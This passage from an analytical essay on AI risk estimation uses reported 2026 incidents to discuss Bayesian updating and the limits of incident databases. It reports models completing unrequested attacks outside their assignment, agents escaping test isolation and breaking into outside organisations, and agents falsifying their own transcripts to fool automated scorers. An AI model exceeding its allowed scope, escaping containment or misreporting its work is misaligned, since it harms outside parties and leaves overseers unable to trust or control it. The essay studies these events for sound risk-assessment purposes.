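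0.082 × 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00000082

or about one session in 1.2 million. With ten million sessions a day, that would still be about eight a day. Both adjustments are guesses, and the true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower. AISI's 8% is more directly useful for the last factor in the chain for tests, the chance that an agent misbehaves once isolation has failed.

In September AISI reported results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in a full simulation, again with OpenAI's cyber filters off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, and Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This looks like the opposite of OpenAI's finding that Astra misbehaved less than Sol in simulated coding work.

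Both results can be right, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. AISI's results would be the same if each model had tried to attack in 30% of runs, with Sol succeeding in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%. An assessor cannot tell whether Astra is less restrained or only more skilled without knowing the share of runs in which each model tried. The answer makes little difference to the chance of harm, since Astra completed 4.6 times as many attacks either way.

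### How far one incident should move an estimate

Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or one in 23,501. AISI's rate of unsanctioned actions is about 1,900 times higher. The two used different models and tasks, and break-ins are presumably rarer than unsanctioned actions, but much of the gap may come from which runs were counted. Anthropic counted runs in which a model *could* have obtained internet access, and doesn't say how many had a live connection. If only 73 did, its rate would match AISI's.

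The missing number matters a great deal for updating an estimate. Suppose that before July an assessor put the chance of a break-in at one in 10,000 runs with a live connection, and held that view about as firmly as if one break-in had occurred in 10,000 earlier runs. A standard form of Bayes' theorem for event rates adds the new evidence to that imaginary record:

new estimate = (1 + new incidents) ÷ (10,000 + new runs with a live connection)

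Anthropic's three incidents then give the following results.

| New runs with a live connection | New estimate | Compared with one in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,750 | 3.6 times higher |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Twice as high |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | The same |
| 141,006 | 1 in 37,752 | 3.8 times lower |

The three break-ins can raise or lower the estimate, depending on the exposure, which Anthropic hasn't published. Counting six runs instead of three incidents would raise each new estimate by a factor of 1.75, much less than the effect of exposure. Three seems the better count because four of the six runs came from the same scenario with the same flaw.

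A single incident, such as the unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal in 2026, poses the same problem. If the estimate again starts at one in 10,000, one such event in a few hundred comparable runs would nearly double it, one event in 10,000 runs would leave it unchanged, and one event in 100,000 runs would lower it. Methods for extrapolating rare failures from small test sets also need a count of exposure to forecast the number of incidents.

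The updated figure is based on past events and may not hold in the future. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their tests since July, so isolation should fail less often, but newer models may be better at defeating it. There is little data yet on either effect.

### Do the incidents refute the earlier ratings?

Some people close to the events consider them very serious. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". A critic could reasonably say that published assessments failed, whatever their exact wording, if they left readers unprepared for hundreds of agents attacking a company for days.

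The defence of these ratings is that they were about catastrophe, and none happened. Stolen credentials and code are far less serious than the severe harm OpenAI's framework covers, and Anthropic's "very low" also referred to far greater harm than the company found in July. Someone who thought the yearly chance of catastrophe was 0.1% could have expected several break-ins and no catastrophe, which is what happened. When OpenAI previewed Sol, it also warned that test scores can't account for every use of a model or every tool people might connect to it, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release.

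The defence is right about the ratings but doesn't justify the reasoning behind them. Suppose an assessor had put a 1% chance on agents escaping a test and attacking an outside company this year, and a one-in-10,000 chance on such an attack leading to catastrophe. The combined chance would be one in a million. Since July, the chance of an escape and attack this year is close to 100%, which makes the combined chance about one in 10,000. The assessor could rate both combined chances "very low", even though the second is a hundred times the first.

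The attacks also provided some evidence about the second step, since they did limited damage, but four attacks without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a small probability. If each had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still have been a 96% chance of seeing none. The incidents refute the assumption that the tests were contained and cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate of how far its models were from the Critical threshold. They weaken the support for the catastrophe ratings but don't refute them.

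### Incident databases and uneven reporting

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gather reported failures, largely from news coverage. They are most useful for identifying scenarios and estimating severity. Before July, an analyst might have left agents that recruit each other out of a risk assessment as too speculative, but there is now a documented case with known damage. The collections are much less useful for estimating probability, because they record failures but not how much the models are used. If the number of entries doubles, models may have become less reliable, people may be using them twice as much, or journalists may be paying more attention.

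An incident can enter a database only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed theirs. Anthropic found those break-ins only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. A database built from victims' reports would have missed at least two of the four break-ins. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also appear to have more incidents than one that doesn't search, so comparing developers by their number of entries could penalise the more careful one.

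Incidents that become public get very different amounts of scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The outside investigation therefore largely excludes the weeks of earlier warnings. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

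The records can be unreliable too. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but they could also mislead an investigator who counts failures from the same transcripts.

METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, these researchers would find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active and whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour. For risk estimates, they should also report how many comparable runs had no incident.
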